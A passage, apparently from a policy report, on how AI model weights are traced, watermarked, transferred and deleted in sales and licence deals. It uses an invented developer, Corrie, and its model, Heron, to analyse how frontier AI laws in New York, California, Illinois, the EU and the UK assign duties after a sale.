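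Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most one in 100 million. The pattern in any one document is faint, so the test needs many queries, totalling about 100,000 tokens for the Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo. The test works best when the product reveals the probability of each word, but they also got low p-values by estimating the probabilities from ordinary text replies.

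The method also found a probable mistake in a public record. According to its documentation, one widely used Pythia model was trained on deduplicated data, but the test gave strong evidence that its developers had used the version with duplicates (p = 10^−60). Labels on private models can be wrong too, and a buyer could run the same check before paying.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model using only text it had produced. One method needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another can work with a few hundred, but the developer must repeat the last part of its own model's training several times on reshuffled data. In small-scale trials, the second method became unreliable once the other party had fine-tuned the model on 1% as many documents as were used in its original training.

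A buyer should ask for the training record as well as the weights. If Corrie sells Heron's weights but throws away the record, the new owner loses one of the best ways to recognise a stolen derivative. Developers may not want to reveal their training data to an outside examiner, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles.

A low p-value from this test shows that the suspect model is not independent of Heron's training run. It does not rule out imitation, because a model trained on Heron's answers is not strictly independent of that run either. Corrie would still need to compare the weights to show that they changed hands.

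Other tests don't need the training record but make more mistakes. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) sent small programming tasks to two models, swapped some letters in the tasks and measured how the answers changed. A derivative should react to each change much as its parent does. Each model gave 200 answers. They used 13 source models and 149 possible derivatives from LeaFBench, a shared test set. According to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which introduced a rival method called ZeroPrint, the set includes fine-tuned, merged and distilled models, as well as models given different instructions by their operators.

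The table shows how many derived models each method found when allowed to flag 1% of unrelated models by mistake. *SELF* used a 65-model version of the same test set, so the comparison is approximate, but the method tested in both papers did about equally well in each.

| Method | What the examiner needs | Derived models found | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | Both sets of weights | 98% | *SELF* |
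| ICS | Both sets of weights | 89% | *SELF* |
| REEF | Internal values while the suspect model runs | 63% | *SELF*; Han and colleagues |
| SetPrint | Text answers | 40% | Han and colleagues |
| ZeroPrint | Text answers | 32% to 37% | Han and colleagues |
| LLMmap | Text answers and a classifier trained in advance | 25% | Han and colleagues |

Even a 1% error rate matters when a company tests many products. Suppose Corrie uses SetPrint on 100 rival products, one of which derives from Heron. It has a 40% chance of finding that one, and on average it will also flag about one of the other 99. About seven in ten of the products it flags will therefore have no connection to Heron. A match could help Corrie decide which products to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation.

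*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports better figures for another test that uses only answers. More than 90% of the pairs it flagged were related, and it found over 80% of the related pairs. The first figure depends on how many of the tested pairs were related, so it would fall in a search where nearly every product is unrelated to the model being traced. Another common assumption, which *Stemma* (2026) states openly for its own test, is that operators have not adapted their models to evade detection.

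### Watermarks that a developer embeds

A developer can also prepare for a dispute by embedding a watermark, a deliberate mark in the model's weights or behaviour. For instance, Corrie could train Heron to give an odd reply to a secret phrase. If a rival's product gave the same reply, it would probably not be a coincidence. Some researchers also call these deliberate marks fingerprints.

*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its embedded marks survived compression and that most of the models kept them after fine-tuning on two further datasets. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models* (2024) lists three threats to watermarks: removal, evasion of the ownership check and ambiguity, where a rival makes a competing claim. Corrie could protect itself against a competing claim by giving an auditor a dated, sealed description of the mark before anyone else receives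 the model.

A watermark has to be in the weights before a copy leaves, so it cannot help with copies that are already missing. It also changes the model, which a developer may not want just before release. When a model is sold, the buyer needs to know the secret phrase to use the watermark, but the seller's staff will still remember it.

### Tracing a product to a copy the seller should have deleted

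Suppose Corrie sells Heron to Fenwick, an invented software company, and certifies that it has deleted its own copies, but it has overlooked one backup. A year later, Corrie sells its remaining business, including a box of old disks, to Larkhill, another invented company. Larkhill then launches an assistant called Wren, and Fenwick suspects that Wren was derived from Heron.

Fenwick can start with Kuditipudi and colleagues' test, because it needs only customer access to Wren and the training record that Fenwick should have received with Heron. A very low p-value would give Fenwick a reason to ask a court for access to Wren's weights. An expert could then check the hashes, which would match if Larkhill had used the backup unchanged. If Larkhill had fine-tuned the backup, the hashes would differ and the expert would need Zhu and colleagues' test, preferably with the sturdier version in case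 somebody had disguised the model.

A strong match between the weights would rebut Larkhill's most obvious defence, that it had only trained Wren on Heron's public answers. Larkhill might also argue that both models came from the same older open-weight model, since the test would show a match in that case too. Corrie trained Heron from scratch, so Fenwick could use the records of that training run to counter this.

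It is harder to show that Wren came from the copy Corrie should have deleted. Corrie's copies all contained the same numbers as the one it delivered to Fenwick, so the test would give the same result if a thief had taken the weights from Fenwick's servers and sold them to Larkhill. If Fenwick has trained Heron further since the purchase, it can look for traces of that training in Wren. Finding them would point to a leak from Fenwick. If there are none, Corrie's backup becomes a more likely source, though Wren could also have come from an older version that Fenwick kept.

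A different watermark in each delivered copy would have narrowed the search. If Fenwick's copy had its own mark and Wren lacked it, suspicion would fall on the copies that stayed with Corrie, unless someone had removed the mark. Corrie would have had to add the mark before delivery and record a separate hash for the marked copy. Without such a mark, Fenwick has to rely on the serial numbers of the disks that Larkhill bought and a log entry showing that Corrie once wrote Heron to one of them.

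## Handing weights over in a sale, a split or a licence deal

Fenwick's dispute with Larkhill goes back to a backup that Corrie overlooked when it sold Heron. Corrie could have found it most easily before the sale, while its engineers still worked there and Fenwick had not yet paid. Most of the advice law firms have published on buying AI companies concerns price and liability, but many of the checks they recommend also help to track copies. A more careful sale of Heron would have started with an inventory.

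### Inventory and inspection

Corrie's register has 45 lines: the master copy, the backup at the second site and 43 copies on Stonebridge's servers. Before signing anything, Corrie compares the register with other evidence of where it uses computers. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises buyers to map a company's computing by provider, workload, type of chip, facility and renewal date. It also tells them not to rely on management's summaries and to look for reserved capacity missing from the list of major contracts. The advice is meant to protect the value of the computing contracts, but every entry on the map is also a place where a copy of the weights might be.

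Suppose the search finds four more sets of files. A contractor that tested Heron's safety never deleted its copy, and the storage system at the second site automatically duplicated the backup. Corrie's engineers have fine-tuned two versions. One runs on a separate Stonebridge server for a hospital, and the other runs inside Corrie's accounting software. The record from this step is a dated inventory of 49 copies, which Corrie gives to Fenwick.

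Secrecy about a sale often makes the inventory incomplete. Jenkins, who writes a blog for deal lawyers, passes on a warning that the people who understand a company's technology licences often work in separate departments, and that the business being sold may not know about the sale. An engineer who made a copy of the weights for a weekend test will not mention it if nobody asks. Corrie could avoid this problem by running the search as a routine security audit.

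Fenwick then needs to check that Heron is worth buying. Law firm Milbank's *AI* (2025), a guide to acquisitions in the Asia-Pacific region, tells buyers to review access controls and audit logs for earlier leaks, and to check whether export controls apply to the weights and to any checkpoints (versions saved during training) in the cloud. Shumaker's *AI Related M&A Risks* adds a test for whether the model reproduces specific details from its training data.

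Fenwick can do all this without receiving the weights. Its engineers can test Heron and read the logs on a machine that Corrie controls. They should record the hashes of the version they test, so Fenwick can later confirm it received the same one. The inspection report also lists who had access and when Corrie closed their accounts.

The usual mistake is to send bidders the files to save time. If Corrie gave copies to three bidders, the two that lost the auction would still have Heron, and they might well be competitors. A confidentiality agreement would let Corrie sue them for misusing the model, but not search their storage.

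### What the contract should list

Milbank counts model weights as one of seven kinds of asset in a typical AI deal, along with training data, computing capacity and staff. If the contract listed only "the Heron model", the parties could later disagree about whether Fenwick had bought the hospital version. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, a company selling part of its business usually offers the assets "exclusively" related to that part, while the buyer asks for everything "related" to it.

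Under the seller's wording, Corrie would keep the accounting version because another of its products depends on it. Corrie might also keep Heron's training record if it had used the same documents for a later model. Under the buyer's wording, the accounting software could lose its model. Corrie and Fenwick can avoid the argument with an asset schedule that identifies each version by its hashes and specifies what happens to each copy. The schedule should also include the training record and any secret watermark phrases.

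Contracts of this kind often have a "wrong-pocket" clause, under which each party hands over assets that ended up with the wrong company. According to a 2026 guide on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, these clauses are no substitute for identifying the assets precisely. For weights, the clause must require deletion as well as delivery, because the sender otherwise keeps a copy.

A regulator might also order the new owner to destroy the model. Milbank cites the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders against Everalbum in 2021 and Rite Aid in 2023, which required the companies to delete facial-recognition models as well as the unlawfully sourced data behind them. Buyers now ask for indemnities against this. An indemnity would pay for the loss of Heron, but Fenwick would need to know about any copy Corrie had kept to make sure that none survived such an order. The contract should therefore require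 each company to tell the other where its copies are for as long as both have any.

### Moving the files and changing the keys

Corrie makes one new copy from the master and sends it to Fenwick, which hashes the files and compares the results with the asset schedule. Both companies then sign a receipt giving the copy number, time, destination and hashes. The most common leftover from this step is a temporary copy on a server the files passed through or on the disk a courier carried.

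Fenwick can take custody of the 44 sets of files on Stonebridge's servers without moving them, by taking over the rental contract and changing the keys. But Stonebridge may have to agree first. According to Mayer Brown, contracts for AI computing often forbid a customer to assign the contract without the provider's written consent, and they typically make an assignment without it void. If the assignment were void, Corrie would still be Stonebridge's customer and would control servers holding Fenwick's property. Many contracts also treat a change in the customer's ownership as an assignment, so even a share sale can require consent. Some place restrictions on assigning the contract to a competitor of the provider.

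Fenwick needs to replace two kinds of encryption key. Storage systems commonly encrypt files with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a master key. Replacing the master key is almost instant because the system re-encrypts only a few dozen bytes, but anyone who kept the old data key could still read the files. Fenwick therefore needs new data keys as well, which means rewriting two terabytes on each server. Like hashing the files, this takes about half an hour, and all 44 servers can do it at once.

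The record from this step lists each copy with its old key, its new key and the time of the change. Mistakes tend to involve forgotten old keys, perhaps in a program's settings file or an engineer's password manager.

### While the seller still runs the systems

Fenwick may not have the staff to run Heron on the day it takes ownership, so it pays Corrie to run it for, say, six months. Milbank recommends that such an agreement limit time and cost, list the technical tasks and set an end date. During this period Fenwick owns the model, but Corrie's engineers still have custody of it.

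Fenwick should have a list of every Corrie account that can reach the weights, with a task and an expiry date for each. It should also receive the access log as Corrie's systems produce it, rather than a summary at the end. The arrangement often goes wrong when the companies extend it. If they extend it from six months to nine and an administrator extends every account together, people who have already finished their tasks keep their access.

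Milbank warns that departing founders may recreate or expose the weights, and suggests that buyers reclaim part of the money due to anyone who does. That may deter a founder with millions at stake, but probably not a junior engineer with no shares. Closing each person's accounts on their last day is cheaper and covers everyone. Engineers who move from Corrie to Fenwick need particular attention because they may temporarily have working accounts at both companies.

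### Deletion certificates and agreed copies

Corrie should delete its master copy only after Fenwick has checked the hashes, in case the transfer damaged the files. Corrie then issues a certificate that lists each deleted copy by number, with the date, method and witness. How to delete weights reliably is a separate technical question. The table accounts for the 49 copies in the inventory and the one that Corrie made for delivery.

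| Copies | Number | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Stonebridge's servers, including the hospital version | 44 | Fenwick takes them over | Record of the key change |
| New copy from the master | 1 | Fenwick keeps it | Signed receipt with hashes |
| Master, backup and automatic duplicate | 3 | Corrie deletes them | Corrie's certificate |
| Safety contractor's copy | 1 | Contractor deletes it | Contractor's own certificate |
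| Version in the accounting software | 1 | Corrie keeps it for two years | Licence with an end date |
| Total | 50 | | |

A certificate stating only "all copies deleted" would be false, because Corrie is keeping the accounting version. It would also give Fenwick nothing to compare with the inventory. The contractor should sign a certificate for its own copy, since Corrie has no direct knowledge of what happened on the contractor's machines.

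Sellers sometimes have a legal reason to keep a copy. For example, a court may have ordered Corrie to preserve Heron as evidence in a copyright case. Milbank also mentions clauses that require strict document retention before a deal completes. Unless the parties specify whether weights count as documents, an employee might keep a copy believing that the contract requires it. Corrie should enter any such copy in the register with the reason for keeping it and a date for reviewing that reason.

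### Provision 13.1 and its ETSI counterpart

Provision 13.1 of the UK government's voluntary code on AI security requires a developer or system operator that decides to "transfer or share ownership" of a model or its training data to involve the data custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". The government added the provision after a consultation, as part of a new principle on the end of a system's life. Provision 5.5.1-1 of ETSI's standard has the same requirement. Both provisions are meant to protect against security problems that can pass from one AI system to another.

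Read literally, "these assets" means the model being transferred, and a seller that disposed of it before delivery would have nothing to deliver. TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice* has the seller delete whatever it still holds after the transfer. Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier* instead emphasises stopping security problems from reaching other systems. To do that, Corrie might have to remove passwords and customer records from whatever it sends to Fenwick, as well as deleting its own copies.

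ETSI's (2025) guide to the standard offers some help. In its example, a company that runs a large language model has a policy under which models are "disposed of or transferred" in line with contracts and regulations. The word "or" lets the contract settle which copies are transferred and which the seller deletes. The guide also says that data custodians should oversee these actions. But it only gives examples of how to comply, and the standard's own wording does not offer a choice between disposal and transfer.

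The provision is harder to apply to sharing. If Corrie sold Fenwick a half share in Heron and both companies planned to run it, deleting Corrie's copies would defeat the purpose of the deal. The most sensible interpretation is that the parties must dispose of every copy that the contract does not assign to one of them, such as the contractor's copy and the automatic duplicate. Neither text includes this rule, though, and two companies could avoid it by agreeing that each may keep as many copies as it likes.

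| Deal | Does the owner of Heron change? | Effect of provision 13.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset sale | Yes | Corrie deletes any copy the contract does not let it keep |
| Sale of a half share | Partly | Unclear; at most, the parties delete surplus copies |
| Licence with delivery of the files | No | None |
| Share sale of Corrie | No | None |
| Transfer to a sister company | Yes | Disposal by the old owner, even if the files stay on the same disks |

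The provision depends on ownership, so it does not cover a licence that gives another company a complete copy. It also does not require a certificate of disposal, so Fenwick would have to negotiate for one itself. The data custodian may not help much either, because Heron's could be an outside supplier of training documents that does not know where the weights are.

### The Microsoft and OpenAI agreements

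The public can learn little about custody from a licence announcement, as the best-known licence for frontier models shows. OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of a new agreement with Microsoft that October. Microsoft's intellectual property (IP) rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032. Its rights to "research IP", the confidential methods used to develop models, would last through 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first.

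OpenAI stated that research IP did not include model weights, architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models, and that Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. But research IP did include models intended only for research or internal use, so the weights of such a model could arguably belong in either category. If they count as research IP, Microsoft's rights to them could end years earlier than its rights to a commercial model, and might change if OpenAI later released the model as a product. A register for this licence would need to record each model's intended use and the date of any change.

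OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could now offer all its products through any cloud provider, although they would normally appear first on Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft published the same terms on its blog.

Neither announcement gives the location of any copy. Microsoft may hold its own copy of the weights under its own keys, or it may have a right to use models that OpenAI's staff control on Azure servers. The legal right might be the same in both cases, but Microsoft could run the models without OpenAI's help only in the first. The announcements also leave out what happens to the files after 2032, though the full contract may cover deletion.

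The amendment may also increase the number of holders. A non-exclusive licence leaves OpenAI free to license the same models to other companies, and each new cloud provider that runs them would need copies on its servers. The 2025 terms also raised the possibility of derivative models, because they set computing thresholds for models that would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. A requirement to return or delete "OpenAI's weights" in 2032 might not cover a Microsoft model built from them, so the parties would need to address derivatives separately.

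### Licence-and-hire deals

Microsoft and OpenAI both continue to develop models, so each has a reason to look after its copies. After a licence-and-hire deal, however, the company that owns the weights may have almost no staff left to look after them. Foley & Lardner's *Lehot Shares Insights on AI Startup Acqui-Hiring* (2026) reports that these deals are becoming more common. Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* concludes that AI deals that year were less about buying operating companies than about securing talent and infrastructure.

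Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection in March 2024 is an early example. Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two co-founders, and took a non-exclusive licence to use its IP "in a range of ways", according to a statement by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Probe Into Microsoft’s Inflection AI Staff Hiring*. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) puts the price at about $650 million, of which $620 million was for the licence and $30 million was for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. The breakdown comes from a newsletter, not from either company.

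Inflection remained an independent company and kept its IP, so any weights it held remained with a business that had lost most of the people who understood its systems. It is unclear from the reported terms whether Microsoft received the files. If it did, two companies held the weights. Even if it did not, former Inflection engineers whose accounts still worked could have accessed the weights from their new jobs. After the deal, Inflection should first have closed any such accounts and put a remaining employee in charge of the register.

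The speed of these deals makes a proper handover less likely. Hutchinson points out that they avoid US merger review, with no merger agreement to negotiate and no wait between signing and completion. A buyer would normally use the negotiation and the wait to inspect the company and draw up an asset schedule. The licence may also matter less to the buyer than the staff. Hutchinson argues that it is partly a way to pay investors who might otherwise sue. After Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI in August 2024, people working on AI at Google told the *Wall Street Journal* that they did not know what the company would do with the licensed technology. If a licensee receives weights it has no plans to use, its staff have little reason to keep track of them.

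Competition authorities can look past the form of such a deal. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* on Inflection explains that an "enterprise" can include a group of employees and their know-how if they allow a business activity to continue. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA concluded that the staff, know-how and licence together had in substance given Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots to Microsoft. But the CMA was investigating competition, and it ended the case without stopping the deal. The published version of its *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) also omits confidential information. Even a full merger investigation is therefore a poor substitute for a custody record.

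The companies could create a record themselves by attaching a schedule to the licence. It would list the number of copies delivered, their versions, the licensee's custodian and the date by which the licensee must delete the copies. If the licensee receives no files, the schedule should record that too, because a later investigator would otherwise have to search the licensee's systems to find out.

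### Reorganisations within a group

When a company moves a model between its own subsidiaries, no outside buyer insists on an inventory. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement also covered a reorganisation that turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI reported that Microsoft held about 27% of the new OpenAI Group PBC and named the OpenAI Foundation among the other owners, but it did not specify which company in the group owned the weights. Shares in a parent company can change hands without changing which company owns the weights, but a reorganisation can also transfer the model itself.

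Suppose Corrie transfers Heron to a new sister company, Corrie Models. The same engineers run the same servers with the same keys, so nobody notices the change. But the rental contract for the servers is still between Stonebridge and Corrie. If the group later sells Corrie, the buyer gets control of servers containing a model that belongs to Corrie Models. Transferring the rental contract along with Heron would avoid this, but it might need Stonebridge's consent, even within the same group.

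Provision 13.1 is awkward to apply here because a sister company is "another entity", so the old owner should dispose of the model, yet wiping the disks would destroy the new owner's copies. Corrie could instead treat disposal as giving up access. Corrie Models would create new keys and close the old company's accounts, and engineers who worked for both companies would get new accounts for their new roles. The group should also sign a dated transfer document that lists every copy, and change the owner on each line of the register that day. A later buyer could then see which company owned Heron, and a regulator could use the records to help work out which one had legal duties for it.

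## Which company answers for a model after it is sold

A regulator with a complete record of who owns Heron may still find that no company has a legal duty to keep it safe. State laws on frontier models place duties on the company that trained the model, and a sale does not clearly pass those duties to the buyer. Unlike California's law, New York's amended RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, requires a filing when a model changes owner, but it is usually the seller that has to file.

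### New York's disclosure statement

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer files the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, and pays a share of the office's costs. The official text, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires the developer to renew the statement every two years, after a material change to the information, or "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred", whichever comes first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The Assembly's version of the bill, the New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same wording for this section.

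The statement includes the developer's names and addresses, three people the office can contact, and the developer's owners. A privately held developer lists everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. If five investors own Corrie, with stakes of 40%, 30%, 18%, 8% and 4%, Corrie names the first four. If a publicly traded company then buys all the shares, Corrie fits both rules because it is a private company with a public parent, so it might have to name only the parent, or the four former owners as well.

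These details describe the company, but section 1428 does not require the model's name, the number of copies or the identity of a buyer. If Corrie sold Heron to Fenwick, Corrie's shareholders, offices and contacts could stay the same, and its renewed statement might differ from the old one only in its date. Developers must supply whatever information the office requires, so when it designs the form, it could include lines for the buyer's name and any copies the seller is keeping. Those two lines would make the filing much more useful for tracking custody.

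It is also unclear whether Corrie would have to file after the sale. The statement is required to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, so if Heron was Corrie's only such model, Corrie could argue that it no longer needs a statement. The rule on renewal after a transfer suggests otherwise but sets no deadline.

The office can charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. A year's delay would cost Corrie $365,000 in daily penalties, but its revenue is $600 million a year, or more than $1,000 a minute. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for each later one, when a large frontier developer fails to transmit a document the law requires. The disclosure statement seems to be one of these documents, which gives Corrie a stronger reason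 to file on time than the daily penalty does.

The office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, but not their contact details. A creditor or prospective buyer could use the list to check that Corrie had filed. Even as Heron's new owner, Fenwick would be on it only if it was a large frontier developer itself.

### Why a buyer may have no duties

In addition to the test of who trained the model, the official text of section 1420, the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), requires a frontier developer to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to pass the 10^26 threshold. Suppose Fenwick has revenue of $900 million but has never trained a frontier model. It is not a large frontier developer, despite being a bigger company than Corrie, because the $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers.

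*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a guide from the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, supports this reading. It advises that companies that only use, deploy, license or host models developed by others are not frontier developers. It does not discuss companies that buy a model outright, but the definition gives no reason to treat them differently.

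Corrie remains a frontier developer after the sale, because it "has trained" Heron and selling the model cannot change that. However, many of a frontier developer's duties concern "its" frontier models. For example, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models and report serious incidents involving them. Once Fenwick owns Heron, Corrie can argue that Heron is no longer one of its models. A regulator could reply that "its" refers to the models a company trained. The Act does not settle which reading is correct. If Corrie is right, neither company has these duties for Heron.

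The Act's definition of catastrophic risk is similarly limited to risks from "a frontier developer's" development, storage, use or deployment of a model. If Fenwick kept Heron on a badly protected server, the danger would not count as a catastrophic risk, although it would have counted when Corrie owned the server.

If Heron caused harm after the sale, the Act would let Corrie argue that Fenwick was responsible. The attorney general could not then seek the Act's main penalties from Fenwick, because they apply only to large frontier developers. A victim might still sue Fenwick for negligence, since the Act leaves other laws in place, but a lawsuit after the harm is a poor substitute for a duty to protect the files beforehand.

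The gap is clearest for models trained at universities. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. If one of these schools trained a frontier model for research and then sold it to Fenwick, the school would be exempt and Fenwick would not be a frontier developer.

A buyer that has trained its own frontier model is already a frontier developer. If it is a large frontier developer, section 1428 forbids it to operate "a frontier model" in New York without a current statement, and that wording includes a model it bought. Heron would probably also count as one of "its" models under the other duties. The gap therefore mainly concerns buyers from outside the industry, such as investment funds, which may have little experience of protecting weights.

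The regulator might try two arguments to apply the law to such a buyer. The first relies on the $1,000 penalty, which applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without the required filing. Fenwick is a person and operates Heron. But section 1420 does not define a "large frontier model", and section 1428 requires only large frontier developers to file, so Fenwick could argue that it missed no required filing.

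The other argument is that the Act's definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert". This could work after a reorganisation. If Corrie moved Heron to its sister company, Corrie Models, the regulator could treat the two as one person that trained the model and still holds it. It would be much harder to treat Corrie and Fenwick as one person, because they negotiated the sale as separate companies.

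### Whether fine-tuning or delivery changes the answer

Most buyers will modify the model they buy. Suppose Fenwick fine-tunes Heron with 3 × 10^24 operations. New York's counting rule includes Corrie's original training, so the total is 2.03 × 10^26 operations and the result is still a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer also depends on how much computing power the person used, and Fenwick used only 3% of the threshold.

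A regulator could argue that the counting rule includes the original training, so that anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model is treated as having used all the computing power behind it. Fenwick's reading is more natural, because Fenwick never used the computing power that Corrie used before the sale. Under the regulator's reading, a hobbyist who made a small change to an open-weight frontier model would also be a frontier developer, which legislators are unlikely to have wanted. Under Fenwick's reading, the company would become a frontier developer only if it used, or intended to use, more than 10^26 operations of its own, about half of what Corrie used for Heron. Because intended use counts, it would have that status from the start of the training run.

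Delivering the weights may create duties for the seller. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, and a buyer of the weights can do all of these. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so Fenwick's inspection before the sale would not count as deployment. Delivering the files probably would, unless Fenwick was buying Heron mainly to develop it further.

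This matters most for a model that its developer has never released. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. If Corrie sold an unreleased model in this way, the public would learn that the model existed and something about its dangers, but not who had bought it. Heron is already in service, so selling it unchanged would probably not require a new report. Fenwick could later offer its fine-tuned version to the public without publishing a report, because only frontier developers have to publish them.

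### The transfer clause that New York removed

In June 2025 the legislature passed the original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which dealt with sales directly. It placed duties on a "large developer", defined as a person that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such training. If a person transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, "the receiving person shall be considered the large developer". Fenwick would therefore have taken on the duties even if it had never trained a model.

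Those duties were also stricter. The original definition of "deploy" included using a model, so Fenwick would have needed a written safety and security protocol even to run Heron for its own staff. The Act would have banned any deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The clause had weaknesses of its own. A seller could have avoided it by keeping a single right to the model. If the contract with Fenwick had reserved Corrie's right to go on using Heron in its accounting software, the clause would not have applied and the duties would have stayed with Corrie. At least one company would then have been responsible, whereas a seller that kept no rights could have moved its duties to a buyer that lacked the money or staff to carry them out. The clause also did not mention copies, so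 Corrie could still have held a forgotten backup after its duties for Heron had passed to the buyer.

A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, presented the clause as part of the exemption for universities, which comes just before it in the bill. The clause would have prevented a university from selling a model to a company that also had no duties, but it applied to transfers by any "person", not only those by universities.

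Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without being specific enough. The amendments she signed the following March repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that is modelled on California's law and has no transfer clause. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists the lower penalties and the end of the deployment ban among the main changes, but does not mention the clause. The clause may have disappeared only because the legislature replaced the definition it was in.

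The clause may have been law briefly. Counsel Stack, a website that republishes statutes, lists 19 March 2026 as the date the original article took effect, eight days before Hochul signed the amendments.

### California, Illinois and Colorado

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and uses the same test of who trained the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, but that California does not require a disclosure statement. Corrie could therefore sell Heron without telling the state about the new owner.

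California's SB 53 may reach further geographically than New York's law, which covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such limit. If Corrie had built Heron outside New York, and Fenwick stopped running or offering it there after the sale, New York's law would no longer apply to the model.

Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law takes effect in January 2027, draws heavily on the other two states' laws and is the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also defined catastrophic risk by what a "frontier developer" does with a model.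 The Illinois law therefore probably has the same gap, and a sale to a company like Fenwick could end the audits as well.

These laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that New York's and California's could be prime targets. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the geographical limit in New York's law could help it survive a claim that it interferes with interstate trade.

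Colorado's legislators used a broader definition of "developer" in SB 205, a law about discrimination by AI systems. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* explains that the law extends developers' duties to anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a system. A similar rule for frontier models would cover Fenwick if it changed Heron substantially, but not if it ran the model as delivered.

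### Providers in the EU and operators in the UK

The EU's AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", which it defines as a person or organisation that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Corrie fits the definition if it sells Heron in the EU. Fenwick is harder to classify because it might sell Heron under its own name, but it neither developed the model nor asked Corrie to. A court could decide that buying a finished model counts as having one developed, although that stretches the wording.

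Modifying the model could make Fenwick a provider. According to the introduction to the AI Act, the duties of anyone who modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model should cover only that modification. Fenwick might then have to document its own training data but not Corrie's. A buyer in the EU should therefore get Corrie's technical documents as part of the sale, since it may not be able to recreate them later.

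The security commitment in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice does not end with a sale. If Corrie had signed the Code, a literal reading would leave it responsible for protecting Heron on Fenwick's servers, even though Corrie could no longer control the model there. A more workable reading is that Corrie remains responsible only for any copies it kept. Fenwick would not take on the commitment unless it signed the Code itself.

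The UK government's voluntary code has the clearest rule for a buyer that puts a model into use. Fenwick is a system operator under the code if it runs Heron on its own systems, regardless of who trained the model. But the code doesn't cover firms that only sell models, and it would probably place no duties on a fund that bought Heron as an investment and stored it without running it.

### Three sales compared

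The table applies these rules to a share sale of Corrie, an asset sale of Heron and a merger in which Fenwick absorbs Corrie, which then ceases to exist. It assumes both companies operate in all five places and that Fenwick does not modify Heron. A foreign buyer might also need government approval.

| Rules | Share sale | Asset sale | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Corrie keeps its duties and reports its new owner | Corrie may have to renew its statement; Fenwick probably has no duties | Fenwick probably takes over Corrie's duties and files a statement |
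| California, SB 53 | Corrie keeps its duties | Fenwick probably has no duties | Fenwick probably takes over Corrie's duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Corrie probably keeps its duties, including audits | Fenwick probably has no duties | Fenwick probably takes over Corrie's duties |
| EU AI Act | Corrie remains the provider | Unclear whether Fenwick becomes a provider | Fenwick probably becomes the provider |
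| UK code (voluntary) | Corrie remains in scope | Fenwick is in scope if it runs Heron | Fenwick is in scope if it runs Heron |

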